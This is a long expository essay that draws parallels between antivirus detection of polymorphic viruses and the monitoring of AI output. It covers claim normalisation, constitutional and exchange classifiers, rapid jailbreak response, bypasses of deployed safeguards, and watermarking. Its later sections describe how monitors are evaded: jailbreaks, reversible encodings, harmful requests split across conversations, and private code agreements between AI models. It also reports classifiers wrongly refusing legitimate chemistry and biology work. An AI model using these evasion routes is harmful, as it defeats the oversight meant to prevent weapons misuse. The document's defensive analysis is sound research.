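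The system first retrieved 100 papers by embedding, and an 8-billion-parameter reranker reordered them. A much larger model, Kimi K2.6, then read the top ten together and picked the one that best supported the post. It was instructed to check whether the post agreed with the abstract, whether the specific details fitted, and whether a similar paper conflicted with the post. The chosen paper moved to first place and the others kept their order.

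The competition used MRR@5, which is the same as MAP@5 when there is one correct answer. On the validation data, the score was 0.639 after retrieval, 0.742 after ordinary reranking and 0.765 after the evidence check. The evidence check added much less than ordinary reranking, even though it used a model with about a trillion parameters. It had less room to improve the score because the correct paper was often already in first place. On the official test, the complete system scored 0.763, only 0.005 ahead of the runner-up.

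Results from Rashid and colleagues, who came eleventh on the English posts, show how much the early stages matter. Their language model reranker scored 0.606 on the test with candidates from BM25 alone, and 0.644 with candidates from BM25 and an embedding model combined. To combine the lists, they gave each paper a score of 1/(60 + rank) in each list and added the two. A paper ranked third in both lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317, while one ranked first in one list and tenth in the other gets 0.0307. This favours papers that rank highly in both lists, without comparing BM25 scores with cosine similarities.

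A poor choice of reranker can undo such gains. Rashid and colleagues also tried a small one called bge-reranker-v2-m3, which raised their score slightly on the development data but lowered it on the test data, from 0.558 to 0.542. In Schreieder and colleagues' system, the same reranker reduced the validation score from 0.639 to 0.530. When Liu and colleagues used the reranker on fact-checks, its Success@10 was 72.8% before fine-tuning, well below that of retrieval alone, and 92.6% after fine-tuning on the task. But in Magomere and colleagues' comparison, it scored 0.892 without fine-tuning. A monitor's developers therefore need to test a reranker on their own kind of text before relying on it.

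An evidence check for fact-checks would need different instructions, because the right fact-check for a false claim contradicts it, whereas the best paper for a post supports it. The model would have to decide whether the fact-check settles whether the new sentence is true, and then whether the sentence asserts the false claim or denies it.

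## Removing the disguise before comparing

A monitor that matches by meaning has to recognise a claim in any form. Another monitor could normalise each item, converting it to a standard form, and then use a much simpler comparison. Antivirus researchers were the first to depend on normalisation, which they used to detect polymorphic viruses.

### Running the program in a simulated computer

For viruses with simple encryption, researchers used a shortcut called x-raying. According to Nachenberg, the scanner itself tried to undo the encryption, on the assumption that the virus used one of a few simple schemes. For instance, if a virus moves each letter forward the same number of places in the alphabet, the scanner needs at most 25 attempts to read it.

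This didn't work on complex polymorphic viruses, so researchers wrote a separate detection program for each mutation engine. These programs took a lot of skilled work, slowed the scanner down and often raised false alarms, because the decryption routines could look like ordinary code. By 1997, several antivirus companies had adopted a method called generic decryption, which leaves the decrypting to the virus:

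1. The scanner loads the suspect program into an emulator, software that imitates a processor and its memory. Nothing the program does there can harm the real computer.
2. The emulator carries out the program's instructions, starting at the entry point. In an infected file, these usually lead straight to the decryption routine.
3. The routine decrypts the virus body into the simulated memory.
4. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of memory that have changed for ordinary signatures.
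5. A control module stops the run when the scanner finds a virus, or when the program has run for long enough.

The strength of the encryption makes no difference, because the virus must decrypt its body to spread and so carries everything needed to do it. The scanner can also take its signatures from the long, constant body instead of the short, changing decryption routine, which reduces false alarms and identifies the exact virus. Nachenberg reports that a researcher could now add a new polymorphic virus to the scanner in minutes or hours, although its author might have spent months on the mutation engine.

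### How long to run a harmless program

Most files are clean and will never produce a signature, so the control module has to stop each run at some point. Nachenberg estimates that running each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but at that rate a computer with 1,000 programs would need three and a half days for one scan. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but some viruses begin with instructions that do nothing, so the run might end before decryption started. In 1997, researchers had no agreed way to choose the stopping point, and every product had its own.

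*Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (Fiñones and Fernandez, 2006) describes a version of the Bistro virus that put do-nothing instructions and empty loops before its decryption routine. Some emulators ran millions of these instructions without reaching the virus. An emulator can find and skip long stretches of code that write nothing to memory, but treating such code as a sign of infection also produces false alarms.

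An emulator can also miss a virus by imitating the computer imperfectly. In Nachenberg's example, a virus written for the 80286 processor might not decrypt itself on a simulated 80486. Imitating every type of processor would mean running each file about 20 times. Simile, a metamorphic virus from 2002, read a counter in the processor and quit on certain values, so an emulator that returned one of those values would detect nothing suspicious. A newer problem is that some of the code may not be in the file. The recent malware HONESTCUE has Gemini write its second stage, which an emulator with no network connection would never receive.

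Even when emulation works, it is much slower than running a program on a real processor, as Stepan points out in *Defeating polymorphism*. Fiñones and Fernandez therefore recommend a quick filter before any close monitoring of memory. Some viruses mark the files they infect to avoid infecting them twice, and these marks can serve as the filter. Bistro.B, for example, leaves a fixed value in a field meant for a version number. The mark alone doesn't prove infection, but a scanner can use it to select files for the slower test.

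### Simplifying the code

An emulator can run a metamorphic virus to the end without finding a signature in memory. Perriot, in *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, proposed using techniques from compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's source code into machine instructions. Compilers remove wasted work to make programs faster, and much of a metamorphic virus's disguise consists of wasted work. Perriot lists four techniques, illustrated here with invented examples:

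| Technique | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| constant folding | a = 2 + 3 | a = 5 |
| copy propagation | b = a, then c = b + 1 | b = a, then c = a + 1 |
| dead-code elimination | d = 7, where nothing uses d | nothing |
| code motion | a loop that repeats the same calculation | the calculation once, before the loop |

Fiñones and Fernandez print code from two generations of Simile that do the same thing with entirely different instructions. The first generation writes the name "kernel32.dll" into memory, four characters at a time, and requests the part of Windows with that name. To get the middle four characters, the second generation combines two meaningless-looking hexadecimal numbers, 73B36C67 and 3E7FDEDD, keeping only the bits that are 1 in both. Constant folding replaces this calculation with its result, 32334C45, which is "EL32" with its characters stored in reverse order.

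Decoding all three groups gives "KErNEL32.Dll". Windows ignores capitalization in such names, so the virus still works, but a string search for "kernel32.dll" would miss it. The scanner must therefore also convert the result to lower case. The same step helps an embedding model with claims written in capitals.

Simile also contains its own simplifier, which shrinks the previous generation's code before each rewrite. Otherwise every copy would be longer than the last. A defender can apply similar rules to recover the shorter form. Fiñones and Fernandez consider this the best way to detect Simile, but very hard to build.

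One difficulty is that the order of the rules can matter. Suppose a piece of code applies three operations to a number x: NOT, which gives −x − 1; NEG, which reverses the sign; and subtracting 1. The result is x again, so the code does nothing. Two of the rules that Fiñones and Fernandez list apply to it:

- NOT followed by NEG becomes "add 1".
- NEG followed by "subtract 1" becomes NOT.

If the simplifier applies the first rule, it gets "add 1, subtract 1", which another rule reduces to nothing. If it starts with the second, it gets "NOT, NOT", which none of the listed rules shortens. The same code now has two supposedly standard forms. Adding a rule that deletes a double NOT fixes this case, but a large set of rules can contain many such conflicts. *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting* (Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues, 2006) studies how to build a normaliser for malware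 that, like Evol, changes itself with a finite set of substitutions.

A perfect normaliser n would have two properties, where f(x) is again whatever matters about an item x:

- It preserves what matters: f(n(x)) = f(x).
- It gives all variants one form: if f(x) = f(y), then n(x) = n(y).

A correct simplification rule guarantees the first property. Checking that a rule is correct takes care, because even "add 0" sets status flags that a later instruction may read. If all the rules are correct but some are missing, the scanner may fail to match two variants, but it won't give the same form to two programs that do different things.

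### Templates of behaviour

A simplifier still leaves a list of instructions to compare. In 2005, Christodorescu and several colleagues proposed comparing what the instructions do. According to *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013), a researcher writes a template of some malicious behaviour by hand, and a program matches if it contains a sequence of instructions with that behaviour.

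A simple template for an encrypted virus might have four steps:

1. Read the value at address p.
2. Apply an operation g to it and write the result at address q.
3. Move p and q to the next addresses and return to step 1, until some condition is met.
4. Jump to the first address written.

The template leaves the addresses, the operation and the stopping condition blank for the matcher to fill in. The table shows the template applied to four invented programs. The first two are copies of the virus in Nachenberg's illustration, which shifts letters along the alphabet.

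| Program | Operation g | Jumps into the result? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| virus, first copy | move back one letter | yes | yes |
| virus, second copy, with filler and different registers | move back two letters | yes | yes |
| image viewer | decompress a picture | no | no |
| compressed game | decompress the game's code | yes | yes |

The template matches both copies of the virus, although they have different keys and different instructions. It doesn't match the image viewer, which also decodes data in a loop but displays the result instead of running it. It does match the game, which, like many harmless programs, is stored in compressed form and unpacks itself when it starts. A match therefore shows only that a program unpacks itself, and the scanner still has to examine the unpacked code.

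Filler makes matching harder because the matcher has to establish that the extra instructions don't alter p, q or the decoded data before it accepts the second copy. It also has to work out which instructions can follow which. Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, separate these supporting analyses from the detector itself. They call a detector complete for a type of disguise if it finds every program infected with malware disguised that way, and sound if it never flags a clean program. In the terms used for monitors, completeness is 100% recall and soundness is 100% precision.

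Dalla Preda and colleagues prove that the 2005 detector is complete for several common disguises, provided that the supporting analyses are perfect. That condition is hard to meet, because even separating a program's instructions from its data can be difficult. The proof still helps defenders locate faults, because if the detector misses a variant with one of these disguises, the fault must lie in a supporting analysis.

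### Two limits on perfect detection

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can detect every virus without error. A virus here is any program that infects other programs with a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose somebody has a detector D that always gives the right answer. A virus writer can then include D in a new program, which asks D whether the new program is a virus and does the opposite of what the answer implies:

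- If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
- If D answers "not a virus", the program infects other files, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.

Running the program in an emulator doesn't help, because the emulated program would call the detector D, which would start emulating the program again, and so on without end. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) states that detection is undecidable both before a program runs and while it is running, meaning that no procedure always gives a correct answer.

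Cohen used the same trick to show that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a virus do the same thing. Each version runs the procedure on the pair. If the procedure reports that they are equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it reports that they are not, neither prints anything, so they behave identically. This also rules out a perfect normaliser for all programs, because with one, anyone could test two programs for equivalence by normalising both and checking whether the results were identical.

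These proofs cover every possible virus, whereas a scanner usually looks for viruses that researchers have already studied. *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) showed that even this narrower task can be extremely hard. The proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of values makes a formula of true-or-false variables true. Checking one combination is easy, but N variables have 2^N combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

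Spinellis describes a virus that contains a formula, a counter and a flag that starts as "false". Each time it copies itself, it tries the combination given by the counter, sets the flag to "true" if the formula holds, and adds 1 to the counter. Once the flag is true, it stays true. In the paper's small example, the formula is "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀":

| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
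|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

Suppose a scanner finds a program with the same formula, a counter of 4 and a flag set to "true". To tell whether the program descends from the original virus, the scanner must determine whether any combination makes the formula true. It can easily try four combinations, but a formula with 50 variables has about a million billion. A detector that was always right and always fast would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

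### Why practical detection survives

Both results apply only to detectors that never make a mistake. Spinellis shows that the task becomes much easier if a few mistakes are acceptable. The scanner can ignore the flag and the counter and raise an alarm for any file that contains the virus's copying code, which takes time proportional to the file's length. The only false alarms would be for programs that look exactly like copies of the virus but could never have been produced by it, and few users would object to those alarms.

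Cohen similarly says of the wider result that no scheme can detect every virus, though each virus can be detected by some scheme. The virus that contradicts D has to be built around D, so its author needs to know which detector the victim uses. The defender can then change the detector. The proof rules out a scanner that never needs updating, but regular updates can still keep up with most viruses in circulation.

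Bueno and colleagues object that the undecidability proofs allow a program unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. A program with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n different states, so if it runs for more than 2^n steps without new input, it must be repeating itself. An analyst who had seen no unpacking by then would know that none was coming. Whether a program with limited memory ever unpacks itself is therefore decidable, although checking every state could take far longer than the age of the universe. The problem of deciding whether it will unpack itself within a given number of steps is NP-complete.

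An NP-complete problem can still have many cases that a computer solves quickly. Engineers face problems of this kind when they check chip designs. Bueno and colleagues report that checking programs could handle designs with about 16 one-bit memory elements in the early 1980s and about 5,000 by 2013. They imagined a scanner that could guarantee a program would not unpack itself for the next six months, but had not built one.

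The more practical worry is that viruses could vary so much that any pattern loose enough to catch them would also match harmless files. Spinellis notes that an 18-gigabyte disk of music files probably contains any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns and 18 billion positions on the disk, so if the bytes are effectively random, the pattern should occur about four times by chance. A ten-byte pattern would almost certainly not occur. An approximate detector therefore still needs a reasonably long sequence that stays the same in every copy of the virus, and generic decryption provides one by uncovering the virus's whole body.

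### Restating a post as a plain claim

The simplest counterparts for text are correcting the spelling and translating everything into one language, but neither is as safe as deleting an instruction that does nothing. A spelling corrector can safely change "resevoir" to "reservoir", but to repair "Northfeild" it needs a list of names. If the list includes Northfield but omits a real village called Northfold, the corrector may turn a statement about Northfold into one about Northfield. Translation can change numbers, since "1.500" means one thousand five hundred in Spanish and one and a half in English.

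Claim normalisation goes further by having a model restate a noisy post as one short, checkable claim. Sundriyal and colleagues introduced the task in 2023, for English only, using a language model that reasoned step by step from a few worked examples. The CheckThat! competition extended it to 20 languages in 2025, and the system described in *dfkinit2b at CheckThat! 2025* (Anikina, Vykopal and colleagues, 2025) came first in 13 of them.

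In one example, a post repeats "A 40-ton truck lifted by 2,000 drones" three times, with a link after each repeat. The competition data lists the correct normalised claim as "Thousands of drones lift a truck." This is easier to search for, but it is a different claim because it omits the truck's weight and changes "2,000" to "thousands". If a fact-checker found that 3,000 drones had lifted a 20-ton truck, only the normalised claim would be true.

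The competition scored answers with METEOR, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference and how far they are in the same order. In its original form, the score is

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (c/m)³)

Here m is the number of matching words, P is the share of the answer's words that match, R is the share of the reference's words that match, and c is the number of unbroken runs the matches form. The best scores ranged from 0.134 for Korean to 0.632 for Tamil, and the best score for English was 0.457. They averaged 0.48 for the 13 languages with training data and 0.29 for the seven without.

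It is hard to tell from these numbers how many of the claims a fact-checker could use. With the original Northfield claim as the reference, the Eastbrook sentence (e) scores about 0.91 despite naming the wrong reservoir, because ten of its 11 words match, in two runs. The paraphrase (b) is correct but scores only about 0.46, because it has just eight matching words, in seven runs. A score like the one for English could therefore come from mostly good answers in different words, or from a mixture of perfect answers and useless ones.

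Overlapping data also inflated some of the development scores. One of the models Anikina and colleagues tested scored 0.258 in English with no examples to follow and 0.587 with ten examples chosen from similar posts. The second score fell to 0.432 after the researchers removed duplicates and other unsuitable examples. The original examples had probably shown the model some of the answers. Simple cleaning, such as deleting repeated text and splitting hashtags into words, made no substantial difference.

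Their most successful method collected answers from five systems, averaged the embeddings and chose the answer closest to the average. If one system invents a detail or replies in the wrong language, its answer is further from the average than the others and isn't chosen. But the method can't correct a mistake that most of the systems share. It also can't recover a claim that isn't in the text, and many of the posts depended on a picture or video that the models weren't given.

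### What text lacks

Generic decryption works because an encrypted virus has to decrypt itself inside a computer, and a defender can emulate a computer. But a message takes effect in a reader's mind, which no program can emulate and inspect. A language model can stand in for the reader, but real readers differ in what they know about the speaker and the situation.

Having a model restate the message is a partial substitute. A rumour meant for thousands of strangers has to be clear to people who share no key, so a model with the same general knowledge can usually understand it too. If two people or two AI models have a private agreement, restating their messages wouldn't reveal the secret meaning, although doing so before delivery might destroy it.

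A perfect normaliser would make the reservoir example easy. It would restate the typing errors, the paraphrase and the translation as the original claim, keep the denial in the rebuttal, and leave Eastbrook as Eastbrook. The whole-sentence signature, which at first missed all three repeats and flagged only the rebuttal, would then get all five right. The next table shows what might happen with a less careful normaliser. It adds two ironic posts:

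- (f) "Oh sure, the Northfield reservoir contains lead at ten times the legal limit. And I'm the Pope."
- (g) "Lovely clean water in Northfield, with only ten times the lead the law allows!"

| Version | Possible normalised claim | Alarm wanted? | Alarm raised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) typing errors, (b) paraphrase, (c) translation | The Northfield reservoir contains lead at ten times the legal limit. | yes | yes |
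| (d) rebuttal | The Northfield reservoir contains lead at ten times the legal limit. | no | yes |
| (e) other reservoir | The Eastbrook reservoir contains lead at ten times the legal limit. | no | no |
| (f) ironic denial | The Northfield reservoir contains lead at ten times the legal limit. | no | yes |
| (g) ironic repeat | The water in Northfield is clean. | yes | no |

The error on the rebuttal is a realistic risk. The competition's training data pairs each post with the claim that a fact-checker examined, so a model may learn to return that claim even when the post denies it. If the model drops the denial, (d) can't be distinguished in any later step from a post that repeats the claim, because both have become the same sentence.

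Simplifying code with correct rules can leave two variants looking different, but it doesn't change what either one does. A language model that restates claims may give two versions of one claim different forms, and it may also give two different claims the same form. But Magomere and colleagues found that normalising misspelled claims improves retrieval, so it makes sense to search with the restated version. The final judgement should use the original post, along with any picture and the earlier messages in the conversation. For example, someone who reads (f) in full will see the joke about the Pope.

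## Training AI output monitors to recognise rephrasings

A fact-checker starts with a particular claim and looks for repeats of it, but someone who monitors an AI system often has no particular message to match. They may want to stop the system from helping anyone make a chemical weapon, and the harmful answer could be one that nobody has written before. The monitor therefore has to recognise a kind of assistance, however the user words the request and the model words the reply.

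### What each kind of monitor treats as the same

The simplest monitor of AI output is a list of forbidden words, which has the usual faults of a signature. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing a recipe for mustard but blocking one for mustard gas. A list containing "mustard" would block both, while one containing "mustard gas" would block a history of the First World War that mentions the gas and miss a recipe that calls it something else.

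A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give each text a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. Many classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation classifier, look for subjects such as violence and self-harm. A classifier copes with paraphrase better than a word list does because it has learned from many wordings, but sorting by subject does not separate the history from the recipe, since both have the same subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier that anyone can download, makes this objection to fixed categories. The classifier's developers instead wrote rules that describe both the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism and historical discussion, and generated the training examples from those rules.

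Even a classifier with good rules can fail if it is given only the reply. "Yes, about ten times as much" repeats the Northfield claim if the question was about lead in the reservoir, but not if it was about rainfall. Some newer monitors therefore classify the request and the reply together.

| Monitor | What it examines | Two messages count as the same if |
|---|---|---|
| word list | one text | they contain the same listed word |
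| subject classifier | one text | they belong to the same category |
| classifier trained on written rules | one text | they fall on the same side of the rules |
| exchange classifier | request and reply | the replies, read as answers to their requests, fall on the same side of the rules |

A classifier that only separates harmful text from harmless text puts two different poison recipes in the same group. That is enough to block both, but an investigator who wants to know whether two users received the same recipe still needs the matching methods that fact-checkers use.

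### From one example to a thousand

People who want a forbidden answer use jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers should plan for some jailbreaks to succeed and learn to block each new type quickly. Their method has four steps:

1. Somebody notices a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes variants that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts at this for each strategy.
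3. The developers train a classifier on the variants, together with harmless requests so that it also learns what to let through.
4. They test it on new attempts that use the same strategy, and on modified forms of the strategy that were not in the training data.

The researchers tried this with six strategies and three language models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each strategy, the success rate fell by 99.6% on average for new attempts using the same strategies, and by 93.6% for modified forms. Out of 1,000 attempts that would previously have succeeded, about four using the same strategies would still succeed, compared with 64 using modified forms. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

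Much of the gain came from the variants. When the researchers trained the classifier on copies of the single example, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when they trained it on the full set of variants.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns, the nearest equivalent to antivirus signatures, and refine them until they matched the known attacks but few harmless requests. The patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example of each strategy, but did much worse on modified forms of those attacks.

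One example was therefore enough to block most attacks of its own type. The test can't show whether an example of one type would help against another, because the classifier was trained on an example of every type. The researchers also chose the modified forms in advance, whereas an adaptive sender would design new ones after encountering the updated classifier.

### How this compares with antivirus updates

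Nachenberg reported that generic decryption let a researcher add a new polymorphic virus to a scanner in minutes or hours. *Rapid Response* reports how many examples a monitor needs, not how long an update takes, so the two fields are hard to compare on speed. Adding a virus signature leaves the old ones unchanged, but retraining a classifier can change its score for any text. Before using the new version, developers need to check that it still catches old attacks and doesn't block harmless requests more often.

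In both fields, nobody is protected until someone notices the first case. A quick update can still prevent most of the damage from a virus that spreads over several weeks. Peng and colleagues think the same is true of AI misuse that takes many exchanges, or in which each failure does little harm. They warn that updating afterwards may not be enough if a single reply could cause a disaster.

Anthropic had to make such an update in 2026, after an Amazon report described a way to bypass the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. The technique had prompted US export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The blocking rate is close to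 the 99.6% for familiar attacks in *Rapid Response*, but it covers only the technique Amazon reported. A sender who modified that technique might get past the classifier more often.

### Generating examples from written rules

A developer can also generate variants before any attack happens. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons classes explanations of school chemistry as harmless and advice on acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful. A language model wrote requests and replies for each rule. The researchers then translated and paraphrased them, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined these changes. Classifiers trained on more kinds of change were generally better at catching attacks.

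The system has one classifier for requests and another for replies. The reply classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces, and stops the reply if the score gets too high. At each token, it tries to predict whether the complete reply will be harmful.

About 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break an early version with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but this version was unusable because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

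The researchers then extended the rules for harmless content and reset the thresholds. They tested the improved classifiers on computer-generated jailbreak attempts, including 5,681 that used strategies or changes absent from the training data. The model blocked 14% of the attempts without classifiers and more than 95% with them. The result with classifiers may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose thresholds that worked well on the same attempts.

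The improved system used 23.7% more computing power and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so the people with the most reason to ask legitimate chemistry questions were also the most likely to be wrongly refused.

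A public trial in February 2025 was a harder test. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The task was easier than it would normally be, because a program showed participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

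### Judging the reply together with the request

Further testing showed that separate classifiers could miss a harmful exchange when neither the request nor the reply looked harmful by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an exchange classifier, which examines each part of the reply alongside the request. If the request gives a harmless word a special meaning, the exchange classifier can use that meaning when the word appears in the reply.

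The new classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers put one that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier examines everything and passes on anything suspicious, about 10% of traffic. It can raise many false alarms because the user gets a refusal only if the second classifier agrees. If the first uses a third as much compute per exchange as the second, the pair uses 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43 times as much as running the second on everything. With newer models and more efficient software, total compute fell by a factor of 5.4. The final version replaces the first stage with a classifier that uses the guarded model's internal activity and needs even less compute.

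The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
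| two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| two stages, using internal activity | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system requires only about 1% extra compute to guard the model Claude Opus 4.

The evidence for better protection is weaker because there were few failures. The exchange classifier had about half as many failures per attempt as the separate classifiers. But if the two systems were equally strong and every attempt had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer failures about a quarter of the time. The prizes and questions also changed between some of the tests. Nobody in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts found some using automated tools and a lot of effort.

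Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the earlier figure came from a different set of rules and a small sample. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is about a third. The 0.05% counts every refusal, including any that were justified, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower.

### Harmless work and unmonitored traffic

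A low average rate of wrong refusals can hide a high rate in one field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* points out that researchers looking for a treatment sometimes have to produce the dangerous compounds that cause the disease. Legitimate and malicious users may then need the same help, and no rewording of the rules can tell them apart from the text alone. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred some areas such as virology. Before then, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports, the safeguards had kept some independent testers from fully evaluating Fable 5, because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

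A classifier with high recall in a test can still fail in use if it never examines some of the traffic or if its alarm doesn't stop the reply. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 11 months on 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). In the 2025 prize programme, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the reply classifier had raised an alarm.

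Anthropic has since added a check that covers whole conversations, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the text.

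On Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which may also miss harmful conversations. Because most conversations are harmless, even a 1% rate means many false alarms, so the check is better suited to choosing conversations for review than to blocking them. Since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

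### The argument that no filter can judge meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that better classifiers can't fully solve the problem. They rely partly on Cohen's result that virus detection is undecidable, which is relevant because language models write programs. They add two arguments that also apply to ordinary text.

One concerns reversible transformations, which change a text in such a way that someone who knows the method can recover the original. Suppose a monitor sees only replies, permits a text p and blocks a text q:

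1. Some reversible transformation turns q into p.
2. If the model can apply it and the user can reverse it, the user who receives p can recover q.
3. The monitor should therefore block p as well.
4. The same reasoning applies to every text it permits, so it must either block everything or permit everything.

The private agreement that any mention of Northfield means "go ahead" is a small example.

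The proof requires a model that can carry out any transformation and a monitor that must never let harmful content through. Like Cohen's proof, it rules out only a perfect monitor. In practice, almost every reply that looks harmless is harmless.

They also argue that a user can divide something harmful into harmless parts. If the user requests each part in a separate conversation, a monitor that examines one conversation at a time has nothing to flag. The same argument applies to any rule about single texts, including a word list.

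The user must already know how to divide the task and put the parts together. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this limit with the alphabet. A model must be allowed to write individual letters, and any forbidden text consists of letters, but a user who knows which letters to ask for already has the text. The danger is greatest when the overall plan is easy to find and the parts are difficult to produce.

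### Context, accounts and cost

The first argument is weaker against an exchange classifier, because if the user explains a transformation to the model, the monitor can find the explanation in the request. Sharma and colleagues had already trained their request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to monitors that consider requests and replies together, but they argue that these monitors would still face undecidability and requests split into parts.

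Checking whole conversations helps when the parts of a request are in the same conversation, but when they are spread over several, the monitor has to track the account. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem, with user monitoring and access controls. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. A sender who tries ten wordings against a monitor with 80% recall will probably get at least one through, but will also set off eight alarms on average. Those alarms could lead to a suspension before the sender finds a wording that works, unless they spread the attempts over many accounts.

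Anthropic also offers trusted access programmes for biology, which base part of the access decision on checking the user instead of judging the text. These programmes suit cases where a researcher and an attacker would ask for the same thing.

A monitor can still be worthwhile even if it only makes misuse harder. Disguising a request often makes the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science questions in two ways, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. Rewording can also change the question. In a sample of prompts from the 2025 prize programme, even a model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer only about 16% of the time, probably because many of the prompts no longer asked for the forbidden information.

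Long tasks make it even harder for an attacker to succeed. Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker who has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. For ten steps, the chance of getting every answer in detail is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and an attacker can retry a step. A universal jailbreak would remove most of this protection because it works on nearly every step.

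Finding a method that worked against the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours in the 2026 comparison, and the only case against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Anyone who then learns the method can reuse it without repeating that search, until the developer notices and updates the monitor.

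## Recognising AI-written text after it has been paraphrased

A monitor can check an AI system's replies as the system writes them, but afterwards anyone can copy a reply, reword it and post it elsewhere. People who find the text may want to know where it came from. A teacher might ask whether a pupil wrote an essay, or an AI company whether its model wrote the messages used in a fraud.

Whether a machine wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text repeats a particular message. If a resident and a chatbot both repeated the false claim about lead in the Northfield reservoir, a fact-checker would treat their sentences as the same claim. A monitor that flagged all AI-written text about the reservoir would miss the resident's sentence and would also flag a chatbot's accurate summary of the fact-check.

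Paraphrase also makes authorship unclear, because someone who rewrites every sentence of a chatbot's answer by hand is putting the chatbot's content into their own words.

### A watermark in the choice of words

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer places in a model's output so that a detector with the key can recognise it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put the pattern in the choice of words (strictly, tokens). For each new word:

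1. The model scores every word in its vocabulary by how well it would fit next.
2. A secret key and the previous word together determine a random selection of the vocabulary. These are the marked words, and they make up a share γ of the total, for example half.
3. The generator adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of every marked word.
4. The model picks the next word partly by chance, as usual, using the new scores.

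A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a marked word by e², or about 7.4. If two words fit equally well and only one is marked, the model picks the marked one 88% of the time. The bonus has little effect when one word is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack". If "Obama" had a probability of 99.9% and was not marked, the model would still choose it at least 99.3% of the time.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out which words were marked at each position, counts how many of the text's T words are among them, and calls this number g. It then computes

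z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

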